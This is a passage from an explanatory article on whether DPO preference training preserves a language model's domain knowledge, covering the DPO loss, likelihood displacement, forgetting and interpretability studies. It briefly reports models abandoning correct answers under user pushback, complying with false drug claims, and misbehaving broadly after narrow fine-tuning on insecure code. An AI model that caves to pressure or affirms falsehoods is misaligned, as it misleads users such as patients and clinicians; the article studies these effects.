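# Does DPO fine-tuning preserve a model's domain knowledge while changing its behaviour?

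## What DPO is and what preserving knowledge would mean

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does with a separate reward model and constant sampling from the model during training. DPO caught on quickly, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models among those trained with it or a variant. Lambert argues that the method's biggest effect was to make experiments of this kind easy to start.

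That ease is part of why it matters whether a model keeps its knowledge. A small team can take an open model, collect pairs that penalise toxic or flattering answers, train on them, and confirm that the toxicity or flattery went down. Such teams often assume, without checking, that the rest of the model is unchanged. Clinicians who ask the new model about drug interactions, lawyers who ask it about filing deadlines, and patients all rely on that unchecked knowledge. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) notes that patients increasingly take medical questions to general-purpose models, and they are badly placed to notice a wrong answer.

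### From pretraining to preference training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues documents well but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT, sometimes called instruction fine-tuning), which trains the model to imitate example dialogues. Preference training, of which DPO is one method, comes next, and many developers finish with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes every stage of such a pipeline. The DPO stage for its 7-billion-parameter assistant used about 260,000 preference pairs.

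Most factual knowledge comes from pretraining. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reviews experiments on how models acquire it. In one, researchers added invented facts to the pretraining text, and the model learned them a little better with each exposure, then lost some of the gain. In another, adding question-and-answer pairs during pretraining helped the model memorise other, held-out facts, but adding them during instruction tuning did not.

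Zhou and colleagues stated the strong form of this idea in *LIMA* (2023), where they fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 prompts and responses. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when talking to people. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that the supporting experiments mostly tested chat, where a change of style can improve results a lot.

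Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the hypothesis measurable by using the length of the shortest program that gets a given score out of a given model. A 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model on some tasks. Post-training (everything after pretraining) cut the necessary length by several orders of magnitude. This fits the view that the knowledge was already in the pretrained model. But if a few kilobytes can bring out an ability, the small size of a later change doesn't guarantee that the ability will remain accessible.

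### The DPO loss

DPO works with two copies of a model. One is in training. The other, the reference model, stays frozen, and DPO measures every change in probability against it. Both usually begin as the same SFT model. For an answer $y$, let $\Delta(y)$ be the distance its log-probability has moved from the value it has under the reference model:

$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

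The quantity that training drives down is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (*w* and *l* stand for winning and losing). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model.
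- The difference inside the inner brackets is the preference margin: how much more the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen than that of the rejected one.
- $\beta$ (beta) is a positive number, set before training, that scales the margin.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The loss falls as the model widens the gap between the two answers in favour of the chosen one, compared with the gap at the start. For example, take one pair with beta set to 0.1. Before training, the two copies are identical, so the margin is 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. The margin is now 5, which multiplied by beta gives 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, and the loss has dropped to about 0.47.

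The formula looks arbitrary until one sees its origin. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is a reward for good answers and the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. This problem has an exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution around and wrote the reward in terms of the model, with $\Delta(y)$ now taken for the model that solves the problem:

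$$r(x,y)=\beta\,[\Delta(y)+\log Z(x)]$$

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choice in which the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. The probability of each recorded preference then depends only on the two copies of the model, and minimising the DPO loss makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

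In the derivation, a larger beta penalises movement away from the reference model more heavily, so in theory it keeps the trained model closer to the reference. But the loss is computed only on prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so it includes a chemistry question only if someone wrote a pair about chemistry. The loss also depends only on the difference between the change for the chosen answer and the change for the rejected one. In the example above, it would have been the same if the chosen answer had lost 10 and the rejected answer 15. The margin can therefore grow while the chosen answers themselves become less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

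### Three things "preserved" can mean

Rafailov and colleagues begin their paper by distinguishing what a model knows from what it does. They want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject. In their account, preference training selects behaviour from a much wider range of knowledge and abilities. Knowledge would then survive DPO almost by definition, but the model could still fail to use a fact it retains when somebody needs it.

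So a claim that DPO preserved a model's knowledge of, say, pharmacology could mean that

1. the knowledge is still in the weights, in some recoverable form;
2. the model can still produce it under a good prompt;
3. the model still uses it by default, when an ordinary user asks in an ordinary way.

A model that reliably uses a fact by default can also produce it, and must have it stored, unless it guessed the fact or inferred it from others. But a model can store a fact without being able to produce it, and can be able to produce a fact without reliably using it by default.

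*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models store a fact but fail to recall it. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. A fact counted as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for it in reverse order. The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. These are ordinary finished models, so the gap exists before any further DPO. Counting every wrong answer as missing knowledge will therefore overstate how much knowledge training destroyed.

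A medical study shows how the three meanings can differ within a single model. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for false drug information, with requests such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol". The two names denote the same drug, and the group had previously found that all five models could match such names almost perfectly. By default, GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 false requests. When the prompt told it that it could refuse and asked it to recall the facts about the drugs first, it refused 31 of the 50. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 300 refusals about other drugs and tested it on 100 requests about cancer drugs, without either hint. It refused all 100 and gave the right reason in 79, compared with 5 before fine-tuning. Since the 300 examples didn't include the cancer drugs, the knowledge behind those 79 explanations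 was presumably already in the weights. The model might instead have learnt to object to everything, but it still complied with 15 of 20 sensible requests, which makes this less likely without ruling it out. The models are now old and the training was SFT, so the study illustrates the distinction between the three meanings but doesn't measure the effects of DPO.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 exam questions that every model in their study answered correctly. After the model answered each question, a simulated user pushed back. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model dropped its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after, although the preference pairs used for DPO contained no overt examples of a model giving in. Scoring only the first answers to these questions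 would have shown no loss, even though a user who doubted a correct answer was much more likely to talk the model out of it after DPO.

This range runs from suppressed knowledge, which is still in the model but no longer shown by default, to erased knowledge, which no reasonable prompt, scoring method or brief retraining brings back. Showing that knowledge is erased takes far more evidence than a low score.

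### Forgetting, alignment tax and collateral loss

Forgetting, in its narrow sense, is the loss of facts or skills that a model had before further training. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) argue for a wider definition that includes any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, its default behaviour or how reliably it follows instructions. They cite an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model whose score on a broad knowledge test rose by 0.4% after post-training on legal data, while its measure of stability across languages fell by 16.4%. The narrow definition would not count this as forgetting. The wider one is also imperfect for studying domain knowledge, because it includes changes in length and formatting that involve no loss of facts. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some drift is a matter of preference or application.

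The alignment tax is the fall in general ability that accompanies training a model towards human preferences. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write the forgetting behind it as

$$F(\pi_\theta)=C(\pi_{\text{ref}})-C(\pi_\theta)$$

where $C$ is a model's average score over a set of benchmarks unrelated to the preference data. A positive $F$ means the model got worse. An average like this suits someone comparing training recipes. For a hospital it can mislead, since a steep fall in one field disappears among a dozen that held steady.

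Narrow preference training is DPO on pairs that all target one behaviour or one kind of prompt, such as pairs that only discourage flattery. In fine-tuning in general, narrow data can have broad effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes two experiments by Betley and colleagues. In one, fine-tuning on insecure code made models misbehave on prompts unrelated to code. In the other, fine-tuning on outdated bird names made them behave more broadly as if they were in the 19th century.

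Collateral loss is a fall in performance in a field that the preference pairs did not address. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) gives a small, clean example. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 pairs about company filings. Most pairs favoured long analytical answers, and the rest favoured the right software tool over a wrong one. Two of the test tasks had no counterpart in the pairs. Accuracy at extracting a company, section and date from a passage fell by only 0.55 points, but accuracy at sorting a query under one of five fixed labels fell by 30 points. The loss function was a variant of DPO, with per-token averaging and an extra term to keep up the probability of chosen answers, so the figures do not carry over directly to standard DPO. The figures also do not show whether the model lost the ability to sort queries or only stopped displaying it after practice in writing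 at length.

### Two baselines

Knowledge loss after DPO can be measured against either the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, or the starting model, as it stood just before DPO. The two usually differ because DPO rarely begins from a raw pretrained model. Rafailov and colleagues set the reference model to the SFT model whenever one is available, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement in the RLHF pipeline that DPO replaced.

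The choice of baseline can determine whether the result is a gain or a loss. Imagine a pretrained model that scores 70 on a pharmacology test, falls to 64 after SFT and climbs to 66 after DPO. The final model scores 2 points higher than the SFT model that DPO started from, but 4 points lower than the pretrained model. Similarly, Thede and colleagues found that DPO after instruction fine-tuning can recover part of what the model lost in that fine-tuning.

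Papers do not always distinguish the pretrained model from the model that DPO starts from. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus the score after safety training, but runs its experiments on the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which had already been through post-training. For a claim about DPO, the starting model is the right comparison because it already contains any harm done by SFT. Comparing with the pretrained model instead shows how much of the original knowledge a finished assistant still has. That comparison is harder to make fairly, since a pretrained model may fail a question because it does not recognise the prompt as a question.

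## The claim that DPO leaves knowledge intact, and the evidence offered for it

People who say DPO preserves a model's knowledge may mean one of two claims. The weak claim is that a model forgets less under DPO than it would under SFT. The strong claim is that DPO does not erode knowledge at all and only changes how the model answers. The weak claim could be true even if DPO did serious damage, as long as SFT did more. Only the strong claim would let a hospital skip testing the model's medical knowledge after DPO, but most of the evidence offered for it supports only the weak claim or something narrower.

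### Who makes which claim

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) has a table matching training methods to purposes. According to OpenAI, DPO suits subjective preferences such as tone and politeness, but not learning completely new tasks. SFT can emphasise knowledge the model already has, but OpenAI advises against using it to add entirely new knowledge. This advice covers what a method can add to a model and does not address whether training might remove existing knowledge. It therefore contains neither form of the claim, although a reader could easily come away believing the strong one.

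OpenAI comes closest to promising that DPO preserves knowledge in its description of beta, a setting it says balances "preserving a model's existing behavior" against adapting to new preferences. It says values near 2 keep most of the old behaviour, and it describes the setting similarly in its API guide to DPO. Both descriptions concern behaviour, as does the test in OpenAI's worked example, where a fictional company wants a more exuberant support assistant. The developer generates 500 pairs of friendly and curt replies, and a second model grades the assistant's warmth from 0 to 4 before and after training. An assistant that became warmer but worse at arithmetic would still score higher. OpenAI also screens fine-tuned models in 13 safety categories, including harassment and propaganda, before allowing deployment. None covers factual accuracy, and OpenAI tells developers to run their own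 evaluations. The company has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) state the weak form outright in *Thomson*, the technical report on a family of models that Thomson Reuters built from open Qwen models for legal, tax and news work. They found that plain SFT could rapidly degrade general ability in their setting, even when they mixed in broad general data, whereas DPO "tends to be much more robust to catastrophic forgetting". They left out a separate SFT stage for that reason. Elsewhere they report that DPO and reinforcement learning did the least damage of all the changes they made to the model, provided that the team took enough care over the preference data and training environments.

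They cite CapTrack, the study of forgetting by Thede and colleagues. Three of its four authors also worked on Thomson, so the citation is not independent confirmation. Under matched training conditions, CapTrack found average forgetting of 2.71% after DPO and 12.66% after SFT. This supports the weak form of the claim well, but it cannot establish the strong form, because the DPO figure is not zero and the average mixes knowledge with style, instruction-following and much else.

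Thomson is not a test of ordinary DPO either. Chen and colleagues minimised, on average over their data, the loss

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\bar\Delta(y_w)-\bar\Delta(y_l)]\bigr)+\alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

where $\bar\Delta(y)$ is $\Delta(y)$ divided by the number of tokens in the answer, which reduces the influence of length. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual loss for imitating the chosen answer, and $\alpha_c$ is a weight that the team set separately for each collection of data $c$. They made it large where answers had to meet strict factual or formatting requirements, and small or zero where the preference was about something like style. The imitation term counteracts likelihood displacement. The team also added rehearsal pairs in mathematics, science, safety, instruction-following and multilingual tasks, to restore abilities that earlier stages of training had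 weakened. They then searched for the mixture of data that scored best on their own evaluations.

Even with these protections, scores fell by 2.92% in coding and 3.29% in writing in the first DPO stage, while they rose by 9.08% in multilingual tasks and 5.09% in reasoning. Neither coding nor writing had its own rehearsal set. The losses are small, and one run is not enough to establish their cause, but they are what one would expect if much of the protection came from the choice of preference data.

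Results from an earlier stage of the same project come closer to supporting the strong form of the claim. To change how the Qwen models answered on contested geopolitical topics, the team edited the weights directly and then ran one epoch of DPO. The score for how far the answers had shifted in the intended direction rose by roughly 75 points on a 100-point scale, while average accuracy on 18 general benchmarks changed by no more than a point. But the team had chosen the final models partly for their general capability, so the stable accuracy may partly reflect that choice. On a separate set of factuality tests, the larger model's score fell from 76.2 to 71.7 over this stage, while the smaller model's rose from 58.8 to 59.3. The direct edit may have caused the larger model's drop, since these scores do not separate its effect from that of DPO.

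Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have come closest to claiming in print that DPO leaves knowledge fully intact. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, conclude from one DPO experiment that "capabilities learned from pre-training are not removed, but rather bypassed". Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, write that general abilities such as factual knowledge "remain unchanged in post-training". Both conclusions go well beyond what the experiments tested.

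### The argument from the penalty

One argument for the strong form is theoretical. If DPO solves the same problem as RLHF, it should have the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a model that stays close to the reference model should keep its knowledge.

The gradient of the loss, which Rafailov and colleagues work out in their paper, does contain a kind of brake. If $m$ is the preference margin, the strength of one pair's push on the weights is proportional to

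$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

As the margin rises from 0 to 5, this factor falls from 0.05 to 0.038 with beta at 0.1, and from 0.5 to 0.007 with beta at 1. A high beta therefore pushes the model harder at first and then almost stops. OpenAI gives this saturation as the reason high values preserve old behaviour. But $m$ is the margin of a training pair, so the saturation depends only on the prompts in the preference data.

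Rafailov and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They did not offer it as protection for knowledge.

Their experiments match those aims. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot the reward a model earned against its KL divergence from the reference model. They made 22 training runs across several methods, with four values of beta for DPO, and tested each model every 100 steps. At every level of divergence, DPO earned more reward than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. However, they measured divergence on the openings of film reviews, the same kind of prompt they had trained on, so a model that stayed close to its reference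 there could still have drifted on other subjects, such as contract law.

The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering single questions in a dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best. The dialogue questions could be about anything from astrophysics to relationship advice, but GPT-4 compared the answers for helpfulness and did not check them against an answer key, so a well-written answer with a factual error could win.

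Only one test used material from outside the training distribution. Rafailov and colleagues took models trained to summarise Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO, so the summarising skill carried over to new material better under DPO. The test does not show whether knowledge that DPO did not train survived, because a summariser can find the facts it needs in the article. The comparison also leaves out the starting model, so it could not have revealed a loss. The researchers called for a more comprehensive study of how DPO models behave outside the training distribution.

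### Benchmark tables of 2023 and 2024

Broader evidence soon came from Zephyr and Tülu 2, two families of open assistants released in 2023 with results on general benchmarks. In 2024, the paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, reported lower mathematics scores after preference training. Those falls counted against the strong form of the claim, at least if "knowledge" covers skills as well as facts. They did not show whether the models had lost mathematical ability or had started to present their answers in a way that lowered their scores. General benchmarks also contain few questions from any one profession, so they could not rule out that DPO had damaged knowledge of cardiology or tax law.

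Few studies of forgetting had examined DPO. Thede and colleagues tabulated thirteen earlier studies of forgetting in language models, of which ten covered SFT and only one, by Fernando and colleagues in 2024, covered DPO. The table classes the 2024 study of the alignment tax by Lin and colleagues under reinforcement learning, not DPO. The belief that DPO did little damage to knowledge rested at that point mostly on theory, scattered benchmark tables, and early findings about the models' internals.

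### Toxic language in GPT-2

The best-known of those findings comes from Lee and colleagues, who used DPO to make GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) less toxic. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. In each pair, the chosen continuation was the model's own most likely one, and the rejected continuation was steered towards abuse using a second technique. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

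After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The researchers used two measures to check whether the model's writing had got worse. Perplexity on Wikitext-2, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from 21.7 to 23.34. F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and the real one, rose from 0.193 to 0.195.

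These are weak tests of whether a model has kept its knowledge. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in an encyclopaedia article are ordinary words that need no special knowledge to predict. The F1 score was low to begin with, so it had little room to fall. The perplexity test also drew on the same collection of text as the training prompts. The chosen answers to those prompts were things the model would have written anyway, so this is the text on which DPO was most likely to leave the model unchanged.

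Lee and colleagues then looked inside the model. GPT-2 has 24 layers, and each contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds information to the model's running internal state:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed vector stored in the weights, and each activation $m_i$ is a number that depends on the text so far and determines how much of that vector is added. A vector together with its activation is often called a neuron. To find the vectors that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state. They then selected the 128 vectors closest in direction to the probe.

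DPO had barely changed the toxic vectors or the model's other weights. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means an identical direction. But the internal state reaching the toxic vectors had shifted just enough to lower their activations. Lee and colleagues showed that the old behaviour could be restored.

This result does not show that DPO leaves knowledge of pharmacology intact, even though DPO left in place the thing it was training against. Toxicity more than halved while the weights barely moved, so small changes in the weights can produce large changes in what a model says. A team that finds its weights almost unchanged after DPO has therefore learnt very little about whether the model still answers correctly.

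### A dispute about the mechanism

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), again including Lee, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same set of pairs. They tested the explanation by activation patching, in which they took each model as it was before DPO and changed only the activations of its toxic neurons, setting them to their average values after DPO. If DPO works by quieting toxic neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in each model reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the effect.

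The table gives Yang and colleagues' results before and after DPO, with their log perplexities converted to ordinary perplexity. The last column is the share of DPO's toxicity reduction that patching the 256 neurons reproduced.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 | Share from toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 21.8 → 23.3 | 0.193 → 0.195 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 7.0 → 14.7 | 0.225 → 0.221 | 3.1% |
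| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 100 → 172 | 0.231 → 0.228 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 5.8 → 7.5 | 0.221 → 0.223 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small activation shifts across all the MLP neurons. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the drop in toxicity was the net result of many opposing changes. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved it away from toxicity into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups at once came close to DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral.

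DPO adjusts neurons throughout the MLP blocks, where, as Du and colleagues recount, earlier researchers had located factual associations. If it had only turned down a few dozen toxic neurons, one could reasonably expect the rest of the network to work as before. The wider changes don't prove that any fact suffered, but they remove the reason for thinking that DPO couldn't affect the facts.

The perplexity results are more worrying than anything in the original GPT-2 experiment. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text more than doubled, though F1, the other check on language quality, hardly moved. The doubling is a warning sign rather than a measured loss of knowledge, because a model can get worse at predicting Wikipedia for reasons unrelated to facts, such as a change in style or confidence. Still, the mild side effects in GPT-2 clearly do not carry over to every larger model. Llama's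 neurons also had the smallest typical shift in activation of the four models, at 0.66%, compared with 16.71% in Mistral. The researchers measured those shifts on toxic prompts, so the comparison with Wikipedia text is loose, but it does not support the idea that small internal changes mean small side effects.

### Maps of where facts are stored

Du and colleagues studied factual knowledge directly, testing whether post-training changes where in the network a model stores its facts. They used a version of causal tracing, which finds these places by transplanting internal states from one run of a model into another. The method requires two statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and "The city of Seattle is in France", which is false. The model sees four labelled examples and then has to label the statement TRUE or FALSE.

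1. The researchers run the model on the true statement and record its internal state at every layer and every token.
2. They run it on the false statement and record the same things.
3. They run it on the false statement again, but replace the state at one layer and one token with the state from the true run.

If the replacement pushes the answer towards TRUE, that location carries information about the fact. The researchers measure the push by

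$$\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

and repeat the third step for every combination of layer and token. Averaging over many pairs of statements gives a map of the locations that matter. In these models, the influential ones sat at the subject, the object and the last token.

Du and colleagues made such maps for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, an SFT version of it, and Meta's finished Instruct model. They used seven sets of statements, of 25 to 487 pairs each, on topics such as which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger and what a Spanish word means in English. One set came from the SFT data itself. The correlation between the pretrained model's map and the Instruct model's ranged from 0.981 to 0.998, and between the pretrained model's map and the SFT version's from 0.979 to 0.998. Mistral models gave similar results.

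They also transplanted states between models. States from the pretrained model almost always worked in the post-trained ones, but states from the post-trained models often failed in the pretrained one. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and develops new ones alongside them. In another test, they trained a probe on the pretrained model to tell true statements from false ones, and applied it to the Instruct model. On statements about the symbols of chemical elements, it was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 96.2% for a probe trained on the Instruct model.

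These results make it unlikely that post-training erases a model's factual memory and rebuilds it elsewhere. But a correlation of 0.99 between two maps doesn't mean that 99% of the facts survived. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues rescaled each one to its own range and set everything in the lower half of that range to zero, so halving the strength of every trace in a model would leave its map unchanged. The averaging also hides individual facts, since losing the facts about a few cities would barely change an average over hundreds of statements.

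The facts were also easy. The location of Paris and the symbol for iron appear many times in pretraining data, while an uncommon drug interaction appears far less often. The task was easier than most real use as well, because the model only had to recognise a true statement after four examples, whereas a clinician would expect it to supply the fact unprompted.

This study doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. It compares the pretrained model with an SFT model and with an Instruct model that had been through several training stages, but it doesn't compare the same model just before and just after DPO. Llama's Instruct models did go through DPO, so the maps suggest that DPO did not relocate simple facts on a large scale. The maps can't show whether there was a smaller loss during DPO, or one that another stage made up for.

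### From unwanted behaviour to wanted expertise

The gap between the evidence and the claim is largest for the GPT-2 experiment, because it tested toxicity, which the trainers wanted to get rid of. To show that toxicity survived, Lee and colleagues only had to find some way of bringing it back, and almost any abusive sentence would count as success. Expertise has to meet a much higher standard, because a pharmacist needs the model to give exactly the right dose when asked in the ordinary way.

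Bypassing should also worry anyone who depends on the model's expertise. If DPO can leave the toxic vectors in place and steer around them, it could in principle do the same to knowledge of drug interactions, leaving that knowledge in the model but suppressed. None of these studies tested for this. Lee, Yang and their colleagues used toxic prompts and Wikipedia text, and the closest Du and colleagues came to a specialised field was the symbols of the chemical elements.

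## How DPO can damage knowledge its training pairs never mention

DPO training on pairs about politeness changes the same weights the model uses to answer pharmacology questions. Whether those answers get worse depends on how far and in which direction training moves the weights. The gradient of the loss governs both, and one part of it helps keep the changes small.

### A weight times a direction

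Each training step moves the model's weights a little way against the gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues work out as

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\bigl(g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\bigr)}_{\text{direction}}\Bigr]$$

where $m=\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)$ is the preference margin. The term $g(x,y)$ is short for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the change to the model's weights that would raise the log-probability of $y$ fastest. The difference in the large brackets therefore points towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor in front, a single number for each pair, sets how hard that pair pushes.

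This factor, described earlier, weakens a pair's effect on the model as the pair's margin grows. That is a reason to expect DPO to change the model less than a method whose updates stay equally strong throughout. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, the model could degenerate.

When beta is low, the factor shrinks slowly as the margin grows. With beta at 0.1, it falls to a tenth of its starting value only once the margin reaches about 29. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that even on easy pairs, whose loss is already small, the factor often fails to suppress the updates that make the rejected answer less likely.

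### One loss, two outcomes

The brake depends on the margin alone, and very different changes can produce the same margin. Here are two models trained on the same pair, with beta at 0.1:

| | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1 | −2 | 3 | 0.554 | 0.043 |
| Model B | −2 | −5 | 3 | 0.554 | 0.043 |

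In both rows, beta times the margin is 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 0.554. But in model A the chosen answer is 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start, while in model B its probability has fallen by 86%. Because the loss and the factor are the same for both models, DPO applies no extra push to restore the chosen answer's probability in model B.

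Model B shows likelihood displacement. Since the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must sum to one, whatever these two lose must go to others. Suppose the chosen answer began with a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one with 0.1, leaving 0.7 for everything else. In model A the share of everything else falls to 0.44. In model B it rises to 0.97, and the pair contains no information about what those other answers are. (Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and have minute probabilities, but the sum still has to come out at one.)

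Several groups reported in 2024 that both probabilities usually fall during DPO, among them Pal and colleagues. Part of the fall is plain arithmetic. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, point to an identity that holds for any prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta(y)]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)\le 0$$

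If the model's distribution of answers changes at all, the answers the reference model would have written lose log-probability on average. These often include the chosen answers, because developers commonly use them for the SFT that comes before DPO. This average drop doesn't force the chosen answers to become less likely, since the rejected ones could account for all of it. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that the chosen answers fall anyway because the loss surface flattens as the margin grows. The flattening slows further change, but it also leaves little gradient to restore probability the chosen answers have already lost.

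*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can drive the loss towards its minimum just by taking the rejected answer's probability to zero, almost regardless of the chosen answer's. That paper and *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also show that the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability grows without limit as that probability nears zero. However, training changes the model's weights, not the probability directly, and the push on the rejected answer's log-probability never exceeds beta. A milder imbalance remains, because the push towards a chosen token fades as the token becomes nearly certain, while the push against an improbable rejected token stays close to full strength.

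### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement and divided it into two kinds. It is benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that asked a model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They ran one epoch of SFT on the chosen words, then trained with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the probability of the chosen word before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over the ten runs.

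| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words of another meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

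In the harmless rows, the probability went to spelling variants of the chosen word. When the two words in the pair had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

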